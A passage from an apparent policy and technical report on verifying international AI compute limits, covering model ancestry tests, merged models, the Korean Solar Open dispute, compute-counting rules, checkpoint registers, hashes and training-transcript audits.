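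Published language models follow this pattern closely, with an average overlap of 0.02 at parents and 0.55 at children. On 176 checkpoints from 16 families, the method picked the correct parent in 95.3% of cases with one witness and in 99.4% when it averaged over all available witnesses. It identified the original base in 15 of the 16 families, and a variant that compares only the strongest directions of change identified all 16. Li and colleagues judged correctness by what publishers had declared on Hugging Face.

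The rule can fail when two children changed in similar directions. For changes of equal size, it works only while the cosine between them is below 0.5. The median cosine in these families was 0.0006, but nearly all the models were fine-tuned from finished bases. Branches that split early in pre-training could be much harder cases. If they trained long enough that none of the ancestor's weights remained, both changes would include the removal of the same old weights. The cosine would then approach 0.5, assuming the new weights were as large as the old ones and unrelated to each other.

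Merges are also easy to misplace, because averaging cancels part of what the branches changed. In one of *Stemma*'s merges, the merged model was 0.00068 from the base, while its two parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 away. Averaging eight branches with equally large, unrelated changes would produce a model only 35% as far from the ancestor as each branch is. An inspector who judged training by distance would therefore mistake the merge for the least-trained model in the group.

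Witness Overlap works fairly well on merged models. With one witness, it placed merges of two relatives on the descendant side of their base 96 to 97% of the time. Li and colleagues did not try to recover the merged models' parents and make no claim about merges of models from different families.

### Missing branches and later training

The regression can only find parents that the inspector has. AlphaMonarch-7B descends directly from Monarch-7B, and modelDNA gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when it was among the candidates. When the candidates included more distant ancestors but not Monarch-7B, one of those ancestors received a share of 0.44, although it was not a direct parent.

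An inspector who has only some of the branches might still learn something about the missing ones. Suppose the inspector has the ancestor, the merged model and three of the eight branches in the example with a limit of 100 units. If the branches' changes are equally large and unrelated, the regression gives each of the three branches a share of 0.125 and the ancestor the other 0.625, but the fit doesn't closely match the merged model. A share of 0.125 suggests an equal average of eight branches, which would bring the total to 150 units. The ancestor and the three branches account for only 75.

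Nobody has tested this estimate, and it would not prove that branches are missing, because a developer can also produce small shares by shrinking a branch's changes before merging. The estimate would be too low if the branches learned similar things. If the changes in every pair of branches had a cosine of 0.2, each of the three shares would rise to about 0.21, giving an estimate of fewer than five branches.

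A developer no longer needs the branches after the merge and can delete them. The inspector then has only the ancestor and the product, and can't tell from the regression whether the product is a merge or the ancestor trained further. Samples taken before the deletion would solve this. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, so inspectors could keep one for every checkpoint they see without storing the weights. With repeated averaging, however, each round overwrites the previous round's branches, so even a complete set of final copies would show only the last round.

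Training after the merge also weakens the evidence. In modelDNA, fitting a combination of parents to an exact merge removes nearly 100% of the mismatch left by the best single candidate. For a merge that was fine-tuned afterwards, the reduction is typically about 40%, not far above the 25% for a model that isn't a merge. The later changes come from none of the parents, and where they resemble one parent's changes, they inflate that parent's estimated share. Developers have good reason to continue training, since it can repair damage from merging, but there are no published results for a long run after a merge.

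A model's outputs are a poor substitute for its weights when tracing its parents. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared images from two generators and three merges of them. On a scale from the first parent (0%) to the second (100%), merges with 25, 50 and 75% of the second parent appeared at 14, 29 and 47%. The order was right, but all three were too close to the first parent, whose image decoder they had kept. After heavy fine-tuning, the method traced only 1 of 360 sets of images to the right base model.

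### Averages of independently trained parents

If a developer matches two independently trained models and then averages them, the parents have no common ancestor, but the merged model may still resemble each parent. No published study appears to have tested whether it does, though one experiment comes close.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, took three vision transformers with the same architecture but unrelated pre-training, called ImageNet, DINO and MAE after their training data or method. They averaged each pair without matching and fine-tuned five models from every average and every original. They then compared the descendants of each average with the mean weights of each original's descendants:

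| Averaged pair | Cosine with ImageNet | Cosine with DINO | Cosine with MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

The two true parents stood out every time. Their scores were probably uneven because the model with larger weights dominates an equal average. The scores are consistent with ImageNet weights about five times as large as DINO's. Two unrelated parents with equally large weights would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average.

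Matching rewrites B before the averaging, so the merged model no longer lines up with the original B, but it still lines up with A if the developer left A alone. To find B's contribution, the inspector has to recover the rewriting. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a way to do this when the rewriting is a reordering. The method compares the two models' embeddings, the matrices that hold a list of numbers for each token. It calculates the rotation that best maps one matrix onto the other, finds the reordering closest to that rotation, and estimates how likely unrelated models would be to fit this well.

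The method tolerates a lot of noise. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embeddings themselves, the cosine with the original fell to 0.71, but the fit still reached more than 99% of its maximum in both models they tested. An average of two unrelated parents, A and B, has the same cosine with A, so in a comparison with A, B's half acts as noise of about this strength. The comparison is imperfect because B's weights are not random and this trial did not combine noise with reordering.

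Thakur and Khoury's centred residual signature, which ignores the order of hidden units, should also survive. For an average of A and the reordered B, the product of outgoing and incoming weights behind it has four parts:

¼ · (A_out·A_in + A_out·B_in + B_out·A_in + B_out·B_in)

Of the four parts, the first is parent A's own product and the last is parent B's. If all four are unrelated and about equally large, the average's signature has a similarity of about 0.5 with each parent's signature, far higher than the similarity between unrelated models.

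Both arguments are inferences, and they apply to reordering. The learned matching that works on large language models also rotates the residual stream, which removes the centred signature, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes may escape their method. Zhu and colleagues' second test still works after rotation in ordinary descendants, but no one has published results for it on averages of unrelated models. Li and Shen's matched Pythia and Hugging Face pairs would be suitable for trying this. If the test worked, an inspector with A, B and the merged model could find that A and B are both related to the merged model but not to each other. With only A and B, the inspector would still find no connection between them.

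## What a shared ancestor proves about coordination

An ancestry test compares weights, whereas an agreement on AI limits what developers do. Getting from a positive test to a breach takes three separate claims:

1. The two models share an ancestor.
2. Their developers meant to merge them.
3. The agreement should count their training compute together.

Two strangers who fine-tune the same published model will produce models with a shared ancestor but have no plan to merge them. If somebody later averages the two models, there is a good case for counting their compute together, even though neither developer planned the merge. A developer can also train branches to merge and then never merge them.

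### Public and secret ancestors

A match is good evidence of a plan only if unconnected developers would rarely match. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

probability of a plan after a match = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the probability of a plan before the test, m is the probability of a match if there is a plan, and q is the probability of a match if there is none. For illustration, the table uses 1% for p and 99% for m.

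| Shared ancestor | q | Probability of a plan after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Published model that 30% of unconnected developers use | 30% | 3% |
| Published model that 1% of them use | 1% | 50% |
| Unpublished checkpoint that has reached one in 1,000 of them | 0.1% | 91% |
| Unpublished checkpoint that none of them has, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match | 0.0001% | 99.99% |

To see where the 3% comes from, suppose an inspector compares one model built on the popular base with 10,000 others. A hundred of these are part of the same plan as the first model, and 99 of them match. Of the other 9,900, 2,970 also match because their developers happened to choose the same base. So only 99 of the 3,069 matches, or about 3%, come from a plan.

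Setting m to 99% is reasonable if the plan is to average weights, but m would be lower for an ensemble or distillation. Lowering m to 50% barely changes the secret checkpoint case, where the probability stays above 99.9%.

If invoices or shared staff had already raised the probability of a plan to 20%, a match on the popular base would raise it to 45%. More matching sites also raise it. If five sites all descend from the popular base, and unconnected developers choose their bases independently, a starting probability of 1% rises to just over half. This holds only if the inspector picked the five sites without knowing their models, because among 17 unconnected sites, about five would use that base anyway.

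Branches that share a public ancestor can also share a secret one. This happens when a developer downloads a published model, trains it privately, and then splits it into branches. The branches match every other descendant of the published model, but they also share the private stage. An inspector can look for evidence of that stage by subtracting the published weights from both branches and comparing what remains. In the published families that Li and colleagues studied, the changes in separately fine-tuned models were almost unrelated, so a clear similarity would suggest a later common ancestor. A developer who splits directly from the published model leaves no such trace.

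### How common public ancestors are

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the models that others built on them. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. Two derivatives picked at random from those uploaded in February 2026 would both come from Qwen almost half the time.

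These shares cover whole families, but Bayes' rule needs the probability for a single checkpoint. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models. If all Qwen derivatives were spread evenly over 66 separately trained checkpoints, two random derivatives would share a checkpoint less than 1% of the time. Real use is much more concentrated. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as the models of six other leading developers combined. The 30% in the example is probably too high for most checkpoints, so an inspector should estimate the figure for the specific checkpoint and model size.

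Even a moderately popular model produces many matches that don't indicate coordination. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes a family tree of 146 models derived from one IBM language model. These derivatives form 10,585 pairs, and a perfect ancestry test would report every pair as related.

Public records also miss some descendants. Lambert and Brand relied on the base model that uploaders declare, and companies that adapt a model for their own products may never upload it. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warn that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees had opened their investigation with a letter to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's Composer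 2 was reportedly adapted from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

Inspectors can't expect contracts to explain such matches either. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, but both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. Two companies can therefore have closely related models without any paperwork linking them to each other or to the model's maker.

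### Innocent explanations of a secret match

The one-in-a-million figure covers only coincidence and errors in the test. An unpublished checkpoint can also reach a second developer through theft, a leak or a licence, which are all far more likely than either. If one unconnected developer in 1,000 had obtained the checkpoint this way, the probability of a plan would fall from 99.99% to 91%. At one in 100, it would be 50%, the same as for a published model that 1% of developers use. A more accurate ancestry test doesn't help at this point, so the inspector needs to find out how the second developer got the checkpoint.

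A licence should be the easiest of the three to confirm, because both parties would have a contract and a delivery date. It may still be part of a coordinated plan, since a developer could license a checkpoint to eight companies it controls. A leak makes a secret checkpoint public from a particular day, so the inspector has to know whether the second developer began training before or after that day. Miqu, the Mistral model that Zhu and colleagues linked to Llama 2, became available through a leak.

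Theft is harder to distinguish from coordination, and a developer caught with a branch has a reason to claim that somebody stole the ancestor. The original owner should have the earlier checkpoints and logs, while a thief would normally have only the stolen copy. But a site in a coordinated effort may also have received only the ancestor, so missing earlier records are consistent with both theft and coordination. Access logs at the owner's site, and whether the two parties later exchanged weights, would be more informative.

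The House committees say that major Chinese developers harvested outputs from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Copying outputs doesn't transfer weights, so it wouldn't explain a match in an ancestry test.

### Planned merging inside one company

An unpublished ancestor and a definite plan to merge can also be entirely ordinary. The Canadian company Cohere made its 111-billion-weight model this way, as it explains in *Command A* (2025). After pre-training, it proceeded as follows:

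1. Fine-tune one model to follow instructions.
2. Train six experts from this checkpoint, in code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual use and long texts.
3. Merge the six experts by weighted averaging.
4. Train six new experts from the merged model with reinforcement learning.
5. Merge these experts too, and train the result further to improve its style and correct faults from merging.

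Cohere chose this arrangement so several teams could work at once, each with its own data and settings. It used 500 evaluation measures, which would have been much harder to manage in a single joint process. More complicated merging methods gave no significant improvement over weighted averaging, so Cohere set the weightings by manual search.

An inspector who copied weights from two of these teams would find a shared unpublished ancestor and would be right to infer a plan to merge. But this would not be evidence of concealment, because the company might have declared the whole project, in which case its report would already include the compute for all twelve experts.

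A merging programme can also produce branches that nobody uses. Cohere, for example, trained candidate models, tried different combinations, and left experts out one at a time to see which ones harmed the others. The regression on weights can sometimes show whether a particular branch contributed to the finished model.

Cohere found that its expert models worked better together when each also trained on a little data from the other subjects, but small differences in the style or formatting of this common data made them interfere with one another. It concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than the best performance from each. Two sites that plan to merge their models therefore have reason to share some identically formatted training data and accept slightly weaker specialists. Finding the same unpublished data and complementary specialities at two supposedly unconnected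 sites would be much better evidence of a plan than finding the same popular base model at both.

### The Solar Open dispute

A public accusation in South Korea in January 2026 depended on whether two models shared an ancestor. The government was funding a 1.46 trillion won competition to build Korean AI models. It had chosen five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some every six months, according to Newsspace (2026). Entries had to be Korean from design through pre-training, which excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

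One team, the start-up Upstage, had entered Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the weights in the two models' normalisation layers. Upstage had built on a foreign model before, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*, which lists the French model Mistral 7B as the base of Upstage's SOLAR 10.7B from 2023.

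Upstage responded the next day with a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, and some 2,000 more watched online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, disclosed training logs and checkpoints and made several arguments, which Digital Today summarised:

- Normalisation weights are similar in most language models, including independent ones.
- The disputed weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model.
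- Solar Open's tokenizer has 196,000 entries, of which it shares only about 80,000, or 41%, with GLM's. Tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%.
- Upstage had used some open-source code for running the model, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution.

These arguments vary in strength. The disputed weights are a small share of the model, but that doesn't show that the rest is different, as Kim claimed, and a small sample can be enough to identify a real descendant. The tokenizer figure depends on the denominator, because the same 80,000 entries are about 53% of GLM's 150,000-entry vocabulary. A developer can also replace a tokenizer and keep most of the other weights. Shared code doesn't show whether weights were inherited. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's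 weights, not if it uses the same architecture or code.

Kim's objection to the similarity measure was decisive, and Sionic AI's own reanalysis confirmed it. The original charge used cosine similarity, but normalisation weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value, so any two such lists point in nearly the same direction. For example, the invented lists (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the positions of their high values are unrelated. Their centred (Pearson) correlation, which subtracts each list's mean before comparing them, is exactly 0.

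For two lists with a centred correlation of zero and positive means, the cosine similarity depends only on how much each varies around its mean:

cosine similarity = 1 ÷ √((1 + v_A²) × (1 + v_B²))

Here v_A and v_B are each list's standard deviation divided by its mean. If both are 0.18, the cosine similarity is already 0.968, the figure in the accusation.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compared four models whose lists of normalisation weights have the same length. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi is an unrelated Microsoft model. For each pair, the table gives the result for the layer with the highest cosine similarity.

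| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Over all layers, Solar Open and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but a centred correlation of only about 0.01. Sionic AI compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other. If Solar Open had descended from GLM, its tenth layer should have resembled GLM's tenth more than GLM's thirtieth. But the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions, and the centred correlation was about 0.01 for both.

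Ko apologised on 3 January, two days after the accusation, and said he had gone public before doing further checks because the model was nationally important. The Phi comparison would have exposed the problem before publication. A similarity of 96.8% is not evidence of descent without the corresponding figure for unrelated models to compare it with.

A low score for Solar Open would mean little if real descendants also scored low. INTELLECT-3, the known derivative, scored close to 1, but it was an easy case because fine-tuning had changed fewer than 10% of its normalisation weights from the fourteenth layer on, despite changing more than 90% in the first three layers. A model that took GLM's weights and then trained on trillions of new tokens might have changed much more, so testing that accusation fairly would require a known descendant with about as much further training. Sionic AI itself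 concluded only that normalisation weights can't settle the matter, and recommended broader tests.

Upstage's records could fill this gap because they covered training before the model was finished. If Solar Open had started from GLM, its earliest checkpoints would have resembled GLM most closely, and its loss would have started low. A run from random weights starts with a high loss, and its checkpoints show the weights developing step by step. Upstage had kept these records, so it could disclose them within a day. It also wanted to clear its name, whereas a developer who had split a secret training run would have no such motive. Records that a developer selects and presents also need independent checking.

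If Upstage had inherited weights from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, as Ko alleged, it would have broken the competition's rules, but this would not have been evidence that the two companies coordinated their training. GLM-4.5-Air is free to download, and Ko never suggested that the companies intended to merge their models.

### Reused weights in Naver Cloud's model

The same competition included an undisputed case of shared ancestry. Naver Cloud had used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers for the language model, from Alibaba's Qwen. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that the two encoders' weights had high cosine similarity and high centred correlation. So the measure that cleared Solar Open did detect a real case of reuse. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve attached to its own model's brain, and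 said it could use an encoder of its own instead. Industry sources put the encoder at about 12% of the model's weights.

On 15 January the science ministry excluded Naver Cloud for failing the originality requirement and let Upstage advance. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that a panel of ten outside experts had examined all the teams' technical reports and training logs. The exclusion was not a finding of fraud. In September the ministry chose a Naver-led group for a separate project, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

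The ministry's explanations suggest two different standards. The Korea Times quotes the vice minister as saying that a team using an open model should have completely reset the model's weights and rebuilt them with its own data. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) published a briefing transcript in which the ministry objected that Naver had kept the weights frozen. An encoder that starts from Qwen's weights and is then trained further would fail the first, stricter standard but might pass the second.

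The distinction may have mattered in practice, because accounts of what Naver did also differ. The ministry said that Naver admitted in its technical report to using the weights as they were. But *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a public report by Naver's team, describes the encoder as "unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn Korean text and landmarks. The two documents may describe different versions of the model. Either way, the encoder has a Qwen ancestor, and whether that breaks the rules depends on how much further training they require.

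A week before the decision, the ministry acknowledged that it had no specific criteria for what counts as building a model from scratch. Afterwards it promised clearer standards, with scores based on how much of the training a team does itself. Some experts wanted a different standard. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that the right to modify and run a model independently matters more than where its weights came from, according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*.

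### Whose compute counts together

An agreement that limits compute faces the same problem of definition. Whether to add up the compute of two related models depends on the rule as well as on their history, and existing rules sometimes add it up whether or not there was a plan. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, besides their rule for merges, the Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute towards a distilled version or a quantised one (stored at lower numerical precision). The teacher's compute may therefore count towards a student distilled into new random weights, even though an ancestry test finds no link between them.

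Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a published model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Suppose a published model took 30 units to train and eight developers each modify it using 9 more. Each developer stays below the threshold of 10 units, and each modified model took 39 units in total. If somebody then averages all eight models, the total is 30 + 8 × 9 = 102 units, just over the limit of 100 in the earlier example.

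If the eight developers are strangers and nobody merges their models, adding up their compute would make no sense, because no single model benefits from all of it. But if one company directs all eight and intends to merge their models, counting their compute together only after the merge would let the company complete nearly all the prohibited training first. A rule that covers planned merges avoids this delay, but inspectors then have to prove that the company planned to merge the models, and a shared public ancestor doesn't prove that.

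Partial inheritance complicates the sum further. Upstage's next model, Solar Open 2, has 250 billion weights and took the starting values for about 2.3% of them from Solar Open 1, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). That is nearly 6 billion weights, as many as a small language model has. Counting all of the earlier model's compute could greatly overstate what the new model gained from it, but counting none would ignore a real contribution. An ancestry test can locate the inherited weights, but the agreement has to specify how much of the earlier model's compute to count for them.

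## Declaring a shared ancestor and checking the declaration

No published proposal for verifying an AI agreement appears to use shared ancestry. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to kill-switches, and none of the categories compares weights between sites. The closest ones, cryptographic proofs of training and rerunning declared workloads, check a single developer's account of a single run. To check declared ancestors, a verifier would have to combine methods that researchers built for other purposes, and nobody has tried that combination.

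### What a developer would declare

A declaration is useful only if every training run has to name its starting point. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for monitoring training through the chips and noted that a developer could easily cheat it by reporting one long run as several short ones, passing off the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. To prevent this, Shavit proposed requiring developers to generate their starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known program, so that inspectors can regenerate and compare them. An agreement that permits fine-tuning has to allow one other starting point, a checkpoint already on an official register.

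For the developer with eight sites and a limit of 100 units, the register would contain these entries:

| Item | Entry in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the starting checkpoint | The same hash for all eight sites | Links the branches |
| Compute behind that checkpoint | 30 units | Counts the ancestor once |
| Site, date and planned compute of each branch | Eight entries of 15 units | Gives the total |
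| Models to merge, run together or use as teachers | All eight, by averaging | Covers ensembles and distillation too |

The register's keeper can group the entries by hash and find the true total, 150 units, without seeing any weights. An honest developer would learn before starting the branches that the plan breaks the limit. A dishonest developer would have to leave branches out or invent a separate origin for each. The technical body in the MIRI draft could keep the register, since Scher and colleagues already make it responsible for sharing information about declared runs.

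Sites that each recompute the ancestor from the same seed, code and data never copy a checkpoint, so the duty to declare it should apply to the point where their training diverges, whoever produced the weights. Sites that average repeatedly keep creating new ancestors, so it would be more sensible to declare the participating sites and the averaging schedule than each new ancestor.

### What a hash proves

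A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to reconstruct a file from its hash. A developer can therefore register a checkpoint's hash without revealing the checkpoint. If the developer later produces a file that gives the registered hash, inspectors know that this exact file existed on the day of registration.

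The hash doesn't show how much compute went into the file, whether any model started from it, or even whether it contains a working network.

The hash also stops matching after any change to the weights, even one training step, rounding to a lower precision or swapping two hidden units. Because a branch's hash looks unrelated to its ancestor's, only a statistical test can link the two models.

Hashes can identify exact copies of the ancestor, and some methods leave such copies behind. SMAT, which prepares branches for merging, needs the ancestor's weights at every site throughout training. If inspectors find the same unpublished file at two sites, the match links those sites however much their branches have changed.

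Developers can also hash parts of a model. In a Merkle tree, they hash each part separately, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single number, the root, remains. They register only the root. To prove later that a part was included, they show the part and one hash for each level of the tree, which is ten hashes for a model in 1,024 parts. FlexOlmo's frozen attention layers would have identical hashes in every branch. But a developer could prevent a match by changing one bit in each layer, so only a match is informative.

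### Rerunning pieces of a training run

A training transcript is a record of how a developer made a model. In Shavit's definition, it contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors load one checkpoint, train it on the data recorded for the next segment, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

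Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the result relative to how far the segment moved the weights:

error = ‖W′ − W₂‖ ÷ (½ · (‖W′ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖))

W₁ and W₂ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, W′ is the rerun's final checkpoint, and the bars stand for distance. If both runs moved the weights by 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. Even an honestly reported segment has some error, because chips do not repeat long calculations exactly.

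The number of reruns depends on how much of the transcript is false. If a fraction f of the segments is false, k randomly chosen reruns include at least one of them with this probability:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are false, rerunning 22 at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one of them. But a developer who wants to hide an ancestor may need only one false segment. The transcript can begin with a short, genuine run from random weights, jump to the hidden ancestor's weights, and record genuine training from there. If that jump is one segment in 100, 22 random reruns have only about a 20% chance of including it.

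Choi and colleagues simulated this trick, which they call gluing, with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in its version with 124 million weights. The weights moved so far in the false segment that it stood out, and an inspector could have chosen it for a rerun. A more careful forger can spread the jump over several invented checkpoints between the two runs. The researchers caught this version by looking for traces of the training text:

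memorisation = mean loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

A model briefly does better on text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show the most memorisation for the training segment immediately before it. The invented checkpoints did not show this pattern. The tests used 1.3% of the original training compute when run on a 1% sample of the data. The pattern became clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights. It seems to weaken towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

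A forger might also search for training data that would push convenient starting weights towards the finished model. Choi and colleagues make this much harder by deriving the random seed from hashes of all the training data, so that changing a single example changes both the starting weights and the order of the data.

The tests can miss a modest amount of extra data hidden in a few segments. The defence based on the seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance. This is a serious gap for merging, since Cohere trained its second round of experts with reinforcement learning.

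Merging should be easy to detect in a complete transcript. Training one branch on more data does not produce the average of eight branches, so a rerun cannot reproduce the merge unless the transcript includes the other seven. With repeated averaging, the same problem occurs in every round. If a site's whole transcript can be reproduced from its own data, the site has probably not received outside weights since its declared start.

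### Newer transcript systems

Storing every checkpoint of a large model takes a lot of space. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by letting the developer delete most checkpoints after each epoch. The developer first publishes one Merkle root for the epoch's checkpoints. A random number that did not exist before publication, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will rerun. The developer can delete the others, and so never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected segments.

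In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step instead. At each step, their system multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller summary, hashes it, and adds it to a signed chain in which every entry depends on the one before. It also replays randomly selected steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

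The practical version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate or alter this program, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a government laboratory. The verifier also takes the initial weights as given. The chain can show that training proceeded honestly from those weights, but not where they came from, so the scheme would still need a register of ancestors.

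A transcript also helps only if inspectors know that a training run took place. In Shavit's system, the chips' built-in software copies the weights held in memory at random moments and stores a hash of them. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, and the owner must account for every hash with a transcript.

This works much better for huge runs than for small ones. Shavit calculated the inspections needed for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, within 30 days. For an owner with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to make 243 chip inspections a year. If owners might be colluding, inspectors have to treat all their chips as one stock, and with 10 million chips worldwide they would have to make 2.43 million inspections a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 a year per inspector, that would take about 2,400 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International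 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### An inspection of two sites

Suppose inspectors suspect that two of the eight sites belong together. Both operators say that they started from their own random weights and have never dealt with each other. The inspection could go as follows:

| Step | Who must grant access | If inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the weights | Both operators and their governments | The site did other work, or somebody deleted or moved the weights |
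| 2. Compare hashes with the register | The register's keeper | The weights have changed since registration, or nobody declared them |
| 3. Run an ancestry test | Both operators, for a joint comparison | The models are unrelated, or the developer disguised them or split them very early |
| 4. Look for a public ancestor | Nobody | The ancestor is secret, or missing from the inspectors' collection |
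| 5. Check the transcripts | Both operators | The sampled segments are sound, but others may not be |

Getting the weights is the hardest step politically. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as satellites, from those that need the suspected country's permission, as an ancestry test does. The MIRI draft lets inspectors request checkpoints only from declared runs, so getting them from an undeclared site requires a right to conduct challenge inspections. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include that right.

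An operator may refuse to cooperate, or hand over a harmless model instead of the real one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. To guard against decoys, inspectors should copy weights directly from the chips' memory where they can, or check that the surrendered model reproduces outputs they have already seen.

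If inspectors can only query the models, they could infer descent from output probabilities, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) does. However, the paper's main method assumes that they already know the model at the root of the family, which they wouldn't if the ancestor were secret.

Comparing hashes takes seconds. The inspectors should hash every large file at both sites, including old backups, because a forgotten copy of the ancestor is more likely to match than a branch that is still training. If they find no matching copy, they would run Zhu and colleagues' first ancestry test and then the second, which also works on disguised models.

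If the second test finds a clear match, the inspectors compare both models with published checkpoints. If both descend from the same checkpoint, the inspectors subtract its weights from both to check whether the models also share private training. If no published model explains the match, the models at the two sites apparently share a secret ancestor, which both operators denied having.

Accurate transcripts of two branches are identical up to the split, with the same seed, data and checkpoints. Inspectors could find the last shared checkpoint by comparing hashes alone, and the steps before it would give the ancestor's compute, 30 units. If the transcripts show separate random starts, at least one is probably false, because there are few innocent explanations for the match between the models. One is that both runs used the same seed, which the inspectors can check. They would rerun mainly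 the earliest segments and any that moved the weights unusually far.

Missing early records don't prove a plan, though a duty to keep them would at least make their loss a violation.

Even if the inspectors succeeded completely, they could not prove a compute violation, because two branches account for only 60 of the 100 permitted units. They could prove only that two operators made false declarations. The agreement therefore has to treat a false declaration as a violation in itself and let inspectors use it as grounds to search for the other six sites.

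### Keeping the weights secret

An ancestry test needs two developers' weights in the same place, but weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If the sites really are unconnected, the two developers may be competitors. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both the inspector and the developer have vetted and that has no outside connection. The developer first submits hashes of its files, then loads the files into the cluster. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs an agreed program and releases only the result.

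Ancestry tests suit this arrangement better than transcripts do. Checking a transcript by rerunning part of the original training requires the data, the code, and chips that can reproduce that training. Thakur and Khoury's test uses only the two sets of weights and doesn't run either model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nevertheless call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They also discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas inside a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-funded state.

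Zero-knowledge proofs would let the developer keep the weights private. These are cryptographic proofs that a statement about hidden data is true, and they reveal nothing else about the data. They already work for fairly large models if the statement is simple enough. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some test text, then proves the model's loss on that text. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

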